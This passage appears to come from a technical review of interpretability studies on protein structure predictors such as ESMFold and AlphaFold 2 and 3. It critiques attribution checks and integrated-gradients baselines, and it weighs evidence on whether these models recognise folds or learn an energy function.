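Liu and colleagues also report that known biochemistry supports 79% of the edges within a track, 75% of those from single to pair, and 63% of those from pair to single. They assessed the edges automatically, without a biochemist's judgement, by applying fixed rules to the text and categories of each edge's two feature labels, which a language model had written. The rules include a list of keywords for the geometry each amino acid tends to favour and a list of the kinds of pair geometry compatible with each structural category.

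One supported edge runs from a single feature at block 12 labelled "Leucine" to a pair feature at block 24 for long-range pairs about 12 Å apart. Liu and colleagues explain that leucine tends to be buried and buried residues meet at contact distance. The edge counts as supported under the rules because "long-range" is one of the keywords for leucine. The explanation is reasonable but loose, since 12 Å is well beyond the usual cutoff for a contact.

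One rejected edge may well be correct. It runs from a block 0 feature for loops, coils and turns to a block 12 pair feature for long-range contacts of about 10 Å. The stated reason for rejecting it is that a loop constrains the backbone only locally, but loops also let the chain turn back so that distant parts can meet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rejections of this kind reflect gaps in the rules. They consider other rejected edges more suspicious, such as one from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteines can form.

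The rules are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Lysine and arginine have "long-range" among their keywords, but glutamate and aspartate do not, even though lysine often pairs with glutamate. Contact features are compatible with all four kinds of pair geometry, so any edge between a contact feature and a pair feature with one of those geometries passes.

This makes the percentages hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated features would pass. Liu and colleagues could measure that rate by randomly reconnecting the edges, keeping the labels and the number of edges at each block, and then applying the same rules. If 70% of the random edges passed, a score of 79% would be only weak evidence for the attribution.

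The check mostly tests the labels and the rules. A wrong edge passes if its two features have compatible labels, and a correct edge fails if a label is wrong or if ESMFold relies on a statistical pattern that isn't in the rules. The attribution scores affect the result only by determining which edges are checked. When each edge is weighted by its score, support falls from 75% to 66% for single-to-pair edges and from 63% to 46% for pair-to-single edges. The strongest edges between tracks are therefore less plausible, on average, than the weak ones, which gives some reason to doubt the attributions.

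A mismatch between attributions and known biology is just as ambiguous. *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes* (2026) reports that, in models that predict whether a protein causes allergies, attributions did not pick out epitopes, the parts of the protein that antibodies bind. The attribution methods may have failed, or the models may have based their predictions on something other than the epitopes. Ablation is a better test of an attribution because it measures the network's behavior without assuming which parts of the protein should matter.

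### The effect of the zero baseline

Integrated-gradients scores depend on the baseline. In the earlier example with activations of 2 and 3, a baseline of (0, 0) gave each feature a score of 3. With a baseline of (1, 0), the downstream feature still starts at 0 and ends at 6, but the scores become 1.5 and 4.5. Both sets of scores are valid because they explain the change from different starting points.

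Liu and colleagues' baseline sets every feature to zero, which the dictionary decodes to its average reconstruction. When the source is the single track, every residue therefore starts with the same vector. Every amino acid differs from this average, so features for amino-acid types should receive substantial scores. Anything common to nearly all residues is already part of the average, so it receives a low score.

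A zero baseline also gives an inactive feature a score of zero, because $z_i = 0$ makes the whole expression zero. As a result, no edge in the circuit can represent the effect of a feature's absence, which can matter in a protein. For example, proline tends to interrupt helices, so a long helix depends partly on having no proline in the middle.

The path from the baseline also passes through unnatural states. Halfway along it, every feature in every residue has half its normal activation, while the other track keeps its normal state. ESMFold may respond to such combinations in ways that have little to do with how it folds real proteins, and the average includes these responses.

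For ESM-2, Nainani and colleagues used a more natural baseline, a run in which hiding a few more residues made the contact prediction fail. A similar baseline for ESMFold should be possible, using a mutated sequence of the same length that does not form a particular hairpin or contact. Features active only in the mutant could then receive scores too, and edges that appear with several such baselines would be less likely to depend on the choice of baseline.

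## What removing evolutionary information shows about what the models learned

Researchers disagree about what AlphaFold has learned. Some think the network uses related sequences to recognise which known fold a protein has, then adjusts the details. Others think it has learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a structure suits a sequence, and needs related sequences mainly to find a good starting point. Khire and colleagues point out that both could be true. One way to investigate is to remove the alignment of related sequences and see what the network can still do. Feldman and Skolnick did this with AlphaFold 3 and recorded its internal states as well as its predictions.

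### The case for fold recognition

In *AlphaFold 2*, Skolnick, Gao and colleagues (2021) call the model "a very sophisticated fold recognition algorithm". They base this on their view that the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, contains every fold that single protein domains adopt. If so, a predictor can succeed by matching each new sequence to a fold it has already seen. They add that AlphaFold 2 has learned how side chains rearrange locally. Skolnick is also an author of *AlphaInterp*, so its support for fold recognition is not independent of this earlier argument.

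In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether predictors build a structure the way a protein folds. Some proteins fold in one step (two-state folding), while others pass through intermediates. They collected 170 proteins with laboratory measurements, 90 of them two-state. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind supplied one trajectory per protein, made with the structure modules that Jumper and colleagues had fitted to every block. Outeiral and colleagues recorded when contacts formed between helices and strands, and classed a trajectory as two-state if the contacts all formed at about the same time.

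AlphaFold 2's trajectories predicted the class with an accuracy of 0.613, averaged over the two classes. A classifier using only chain length scored 0.656. Seven other predictors did better than chance, but none did significantly better than length. The gap between length and AlphaFold 2 is small, about one standard error for an accuracy measured on 170 proteins. Outeiral and colleagues also report that the trajectories did not correlate with measured folding rates or intermediates.

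These results are good evidence that the predictors do not simulate folding. They are weaker evidence against a learned energy function, because a network could use such a function to reach a stable structure by a route that no real protein takes. AlphaFold 2 also had an alignment in these runs, so contacts with the clearest covariation might have formed first regardless of the order in which they form in a real protein.

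### The case for an energy function

Chang and Perez removed that complication by running AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates (known structures supplied as extra input). According to Mehta, the predictions passed through intermediate structures as the network ran repeatedly, and the order in which parts formed agreed with earlier simulations and with ψ-value analysis, an experimental method for finding which contacts exist at the slowest step of folding. This suggests that the weights contain some information about folding. But contacts between residues close together in the chain may be easier both to form and to predict, so some agreement could arise without any learned physics.

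Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, separate scoring a candidate structure from searching for the best one. They propose that AlphaFold 2 can score structures without an alignment but needs one for the search, because the number of possible structures is so large. They use "energy" to mean any function that takes its best values near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape, and they don't claim that it is a thermodynamic free energy.

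To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence with no alignment and supplied a candidate structure, called a decoy, as a template. They hid the decoy's amino-acid types and all of its side chains beyond the first carbon (Cβ). They then scored each decoy by

$$C = \text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times \mathrm{TM}(\text{decoy},\,\text{output}).$$

The last factor lowers the score when AlphaFold 2's output differs from the decoy. For 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, the average rank correlation between this score and the decoy's true accuracy was 0.925. It was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for the task, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the modelling program Rosetta. Without a decoy or an alignment, AlphaFold 2's predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it could not predict from the sequence alone.

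Roney and Ovchinnikov also linked two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to generate candidate structures and the other to score them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This search improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 over an ordinary run without an alignment for 50 of 123 proteins, though it sometimes got stuck on poor structures.

The decoy test does not rule out fold recognition, since a program can recognise a fold by scoring a sequence against known structures. AlphaFold 2 could have learned which residues usually occur in which surroundings without learning the forces responsible. Its score might also partly reflect how realistic a backbone looks, regardless of the sequence. Scoring the same decoys with unrelated sequences would measure this effect. Some evidence suggests that the sequence matters. When Roney and Ovchinnikov optimised sequences to suit given backbones,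 the optimised sequences matched 29.1% of the natural residues, compared with about 5% for random choices among twenty amino acids.

### AlphaFold 3 without an alignment

Feldman and Skolnick ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 single-chain proteins with and without alignments, using no templates in either case. Without alignments, the mean TM-score fell from 0.936 to 0.539, and the standard deviation rose from 0.099 to 0.233. Despite this large drop, an average above 0.5 means that many proteins still had roughly the right fold. They therefore overstate the result when they conclude that AlphaFold 3 fails without an alignment even for small, simple proteins.

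They also compared distogram entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about distances, at different separations along the chain. Removing the alignment raised entropy at every separation, but most for residues 6 to 23 places apart. They conclude that alignments increase confidence mainly in local contacts. This pattern could also arise because AlphaFold's distogram puts all distances beyond about 22 Å in its last bin. Many residues far apart in the chain are also that far apart in space, and the model may be able to predict this without an alignment. Averaging over these easy pairs would hide greater uncertainty about the few long-range contacts.

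The distograms that changed most belonged to the proteins whose structures got worse. Feldman and Skolnick measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_{c} p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where p is the distribution over distance bins with an alignment and q is the distribution without one. Its correlation with the change in TM-score was about 0.72. This is unsurprising, because AlphaFold 3 computes both the distogram and the structure from the final pair state.

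Half the proteins were "Novel", meaning less than 30% similar in sequence to anything in the PDB before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. The probes described earlier did about equally well on novel and familiar proteins, even though the familiar ones had alignments about twice as deep on average (9,513 sequences versus 4,587). This is evidence against reliance on close relatives in the training data, but not against fold recognition, because proteins can share a fold with much less than 30% sequence similarity. If the PDB contains nearly all single-domain folds, as Skolnick and colleagues argue, most of the novel proteins have familiar folds. Testing for fold recognition would require proteins whose folds were absent from the training data.

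A linear probe on AlphaFold 3's internal states supports the energy view. When the model ran without alignments, the probe predicted the TM-score of its structures with an R² of 0.845. The states therefore distinguish good predictions from bad ones even without evolutionary input, as AlphaFold 2's confidence scores did for decoys. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *AlphaInterp* that removing alignments destroys the coherence of the internal states. A baseline using protein length would help, since shorter proteins may be easier to predict from sequence alone.

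### Mutated sequences

Feldman and Skolnick next replaced 10, 20, 40, 70 and 80% of each protein's residues with amino acids chosen to disrupt its structure. They kept the original protein's alignment and compared each prediction with the prediction for the unmutated protein. With 40% of the residues replaced, the TM-score was still about 0.70. Above 40%, the predictions changed much more.

Feldman and Skolnick measured changes in the internal states with cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The final pair state changed little at low mutation levels and then shifted sharply between 40% and 70%, where the distance reached about 0.73. Across proteins and mutation levels, this distance had a correlation of −0.948 with the TM-score. They conclude that the resistance to mutation is already present in the trunk and does not arise in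 the diffusion module. This result is useful for locating the resistance, although the diffusion module depends so heavily on the pair state that one would expect the two to change together.

The pair state hardly changed before the Pairformer, even when 80% of the residues were replaced. But the mutated sequence was only one row among thousands in the alignment, so the MSA module's output could not change much. The initial pair state also includes positional information that is the same for every version of the sequence. The finding may therefore reflect the experiment's design more than a special role for the Pairformer.

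At high mutation levels, the pair states of different proteins moved in nearly the same direction. Feldman and Skolnick scaled each protein's shift to length 1 and averaged the shifts, which gave a length of 0.901, where 1 would mean identical directions. They describe this as a universal path of collapse. However, the main direction of variation in these states correlates with predicted confidence, so a general loss of confidence would move most proteins the same way.

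A prediction that resists mutation gives little evidence about whether the model learned physics when the alignment still describes the original protein. Even a predictor with a perfect model of the physical forces might give more weight to thousands of consistent sequences than to one unusual one. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) also built new alignments from the mutated sequences, and *AlphaInterp* reports that this made no major difference. But a search with a partly mutated sequence can still find the original protein family. AlphaFold 3 also learned from experimentally solved structures, which provide little training signal for predicting that a sequence will not fold at all.

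Without an alignment, AlphaFold 3 was much more sensitive to mutation. Replacing 10% of the residues moved the final pair state by 0.271, and the predicted structure changed drastically. This could mean the model responds to the sequence when no alignment overrides it, or that poor predictions are unstable. Repeating the test only on proteins that AlphaFold 3 predicts well without an alignment would help separate these explanations.

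### Proteins that share or switch folds

Feldman and Skolnick also used SABmark, a benchmark of proteins with similar structures but less than 25% sequence identity. They chose five groups of 20 and compared the residues that match in published structural alignments. With MSAs, the predicted structures of these matching regions differed by 3.13 Å on average, and their pair states became noticeably more alike only after the Pairformer. Without MSAs, the predicted structures differed by 12.8 Å. Unmatched residues from the same proteins differed by 21.7 Å with MSAs and 23.2 Å without.

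All the SABmark structures predate AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, so the poor results without MSAs suggest that the network does not store a simple lookup table from sequence to structure. It may still retain some information about the folds, since 12.8 Å is well below the control, but the control is easy to beat because it compares random residues.

The fold-switching test covers the opposite case, where the sequences are nearly the same but part of the structure differs. AlphaFold 3 gave almost the same prediction for both structures in a pair and was less confident about the part that switches (average pLDDT of 77.4, compared with 82.3 elsewhere). Without an MSA, the average error in the switching part rose from 7.35 to 10.0 Å.

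A model that returns one fold could be using either recognition or energy minimisation, because both methods would give nearly the same answer for nearly identical inputs. The average error also combines the two folds, so a model that predicted one real structure well, with an error of 2 Å, and the other poorly, with an error of 12.7 Å, would average 7.35 Å. It would be more informative to know which fold AlphaFold 3 predicts and whether that fold is the more stable one under the experimental conditions.

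### Which related sequences matter

The tests so far compared a full alignment with none. Feldman and Skolnick also tested damaged alignments for the 200 novel proteins. Removing sequences had little effect on accuracy, even when only 1% remained, an average of 47 sequences. They also shuffled the letters within columns, which keeps the frequency of each amino acid in a column but breaks the column's correlation with others. Accuracy stayed largely intact with up to 40% of the columns shuffled, and the average prediction still had the right overall fold with 99% shuffled.

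This matters because covariation between columns is the usual explanation for how alignments reveal contacts. A pair of columns keeps its covariation only if neither is shuffled, so only about 36% of pairs still have it at 40% shuffling, and almost none do at 99%. AlphaFold 3 can therefore often find the fold from the frequencies at each position, without information about which positions vary together. Fold-recognition programs can use such frequency profiles, so this fits the view of Skolnick and colleagues. But a profile could also help a network that scores structures by energy, for example by showing which positions have to be oily.

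Feldman and Skolnick then tested alignments of only 1, 5 or 10 related sequences, in 61 proteins with enough relatives at each level of similarity. Even ten sequences at least 80% identical to the target barely improved predictions over using no alignment. Sequences 50–70% identical or less than 30% identical helped more, and a random selection of relatives helped most. Adding 100 unrelated sequences did not help. The network therefore needs related sequences that differ enough from the target.

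The result for similar sequences may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. They took the closest matches first and ignored gaps when they calculated identity, so the closest match could be almost a copy of part of the target and add little new information. Choosing sequences close to 80% identity, with few gaps, would test more fairly whether close relatives can help.

With a single related sequence, every position is either conserved (the same as in the target) or variable. Feldman and Skolnick took the long-range contacts that AlphaFold 3 predicted with the full alignment and counted how many it also predicted with just that one related sequence.

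| Related sequence | Variable positions | Contacts found: both conserved | One conserved | Both variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% identical | 27.6% | 0.315 | Not given | Not given |
| Less than 30% identical | 86.2% | 0.675 | 0.601 | 0.514 |
| Chosen at random | 73.3% | 0.671 | 0.627 | 0.454 |

They suggest that residues conserved in a distant relative are probably essential to the structure and act as anchors for the rest of the prediction. These residues may also be easier to predict for other reasons, such as lying in the protein's core. Checking how often AlphaFold 3 finds the same contacts without an alignment would show how much conservation contributes.

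In a broader test of 183 proteins, predictions from five sequences that were 30–60% identical to the target had a mean TM-score of 0.88 against the prediction from the full alignment, and predictions from ten had 0.92. Accuracy rose between one and ten sequences and depended on which sequences were used, so Feldman and Skolnick's results are more gradual than their description of the need for an alignment as nearly all-or-nothing.

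They take the benefit of so few sequences as a sign that an alignment activates structural knowledge stored in the weights. An energy function could also explain the benefit, because if two dissimilar sequences have the same fold, the network can reject any structure that suits only one of them.

### AlphaFold 2 with a template and one sequence

Gut and Lemmin (2024), in *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, tested the energy hypothesis by giving AlphaFold 2 a single sequence and a structural template, either correct or deliberately damaged, instead of an alignment. They did not examine the model's internal states, so their evidence concerns only its behaviour.

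When the template had a correct backbone but no Cβ atoms, AlphaFold 2's average TM-score on CASP14 proteins was 0.41. Adding Cβ atoms at positions calculated by a simple rule raised it to 0.98. AlphaFold 2 then placed the remaining side-chain atoms about as accurately as FASPR, a program designed for that purpose (errors of 0.91 and 0.90 Å). The failure without Cβ atoms probably reflects the template format more than physics, since AlphaFold 2 uses the distances between Cβ atoms as part of its template input.

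Gut and Lemmin also damaged complete templates. The table gives the average TM-score of the template before and after AlphaFold 2 processed it.

| Change to the template | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 1 Å in every coordinate | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flattened to two dimensions | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Ten steps of RFdiffusion, which gives a realistic but altered backbone | 0.87 | About the same |

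Much of the recovery from two dimensions could come from geometry. Neighbouring alpha carbons are 3.8 Å apart. If two neighbours are 3.0 Å apart in the flattened structure, their heights must differ by √(3.8² − 3.0²) = 2.3 Å, and the network only has to determine which is higher. A protein and its mirror image also look the same when flattened, so AlphaFold 2 must have supplied the correct handedness. It could have learned this from the right-handed helices in its training data.

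The RFdiffusion result is more relevant to the dispute. These templates looked like real proteins, and AlphaFold 2 improved their local details but did not move the backbone closer to the true structure. Gut and Lemmin conclude that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function that works best for local interactions. Their view is close to that of Skolnick and colleagues, who also say it learned local side-chain packing. The remaining disagreement is about how the network chooses the overall fold. The decoy rankings are the best evidence that its scoring also applies to the overall fold.

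### Needing an alignment and knowing physics

AlphaFold 3 may have learned some physics even though it depends on an alignment when it runs. A network may be able to evaluate a structure without being able to find it. AlphaFold 3 also had alignments for most proteins in training, so training did little to teach it to search without them. It performs poorly when they are missing partly because the input is unfamiliar.

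The charge-steering experiments of Lu and colleagues have the opposite limitation. They show that adding opposite charges to the internal states brings parts of a protein together, but not that charge determines ordinary predictions, where evolutionary information may determine the fold before charge has much influence. The network also could have learned this response from the PDB, where oppositely charged residues tend to be neighbours, without learning the physics.

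A better test would use proteins whose fold is known to change with a few mutations. Researchers could predict both versions with the same alignment, with no alignment, and with each version's structure as a template. If AlphaFold 3 favored the right structure for each version only when both structures were available as templates, that would support Roney and Ovchinnikov's distinction between scoring and search. Steering or patching the states at the mutated positions could then show what information the network used to select a structure.

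### ESMFold and evolutionary information in the weights

ESMFold predicts the structures of many proteins accurately without an alignment as input. But its language model, ESM-2, was trained to fill in hidden residues in natural protein sequences, which it can do better if it learns how related sequences vary. The contact experiments on ESM-2 suggest that it did learn this, and Nainani and colleagues found signs that it recognises a domain before predicting the contacts typical of it. ESMFold may therefore get from its weights much of the information that AlphaFold 3 gets from an alignment.

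Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick report that ESMFold's predictions also change less under disruptive mutations than is physically realistic. ESMFold receives only the mutated sequence, so a saved alignment can't explain this. ESM-2 may recognise the protein's family from the remaining residues, which would favour fold recognition as the explanation. A test could find the mutation level at which ESM-2's features for the protein's domain stop activating, and check whether the predicted structure changes at the same level.

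Evolutionary information is harder to remove from ESMFold than from a model that takes an alignment as input, because it is spread through the language model's weights. A partial substitute is to test ESMFold on proteins designed from scratch, which have no natural relatives. Accurate predictions would show that ESMFold can do without knowledge of a specific family, but designed proteins may be easy to predict because their structures are often unusually regular. The most useful test would compare designed proteins whose folds are missing from the training data with natural proteins of similar length and regularity.
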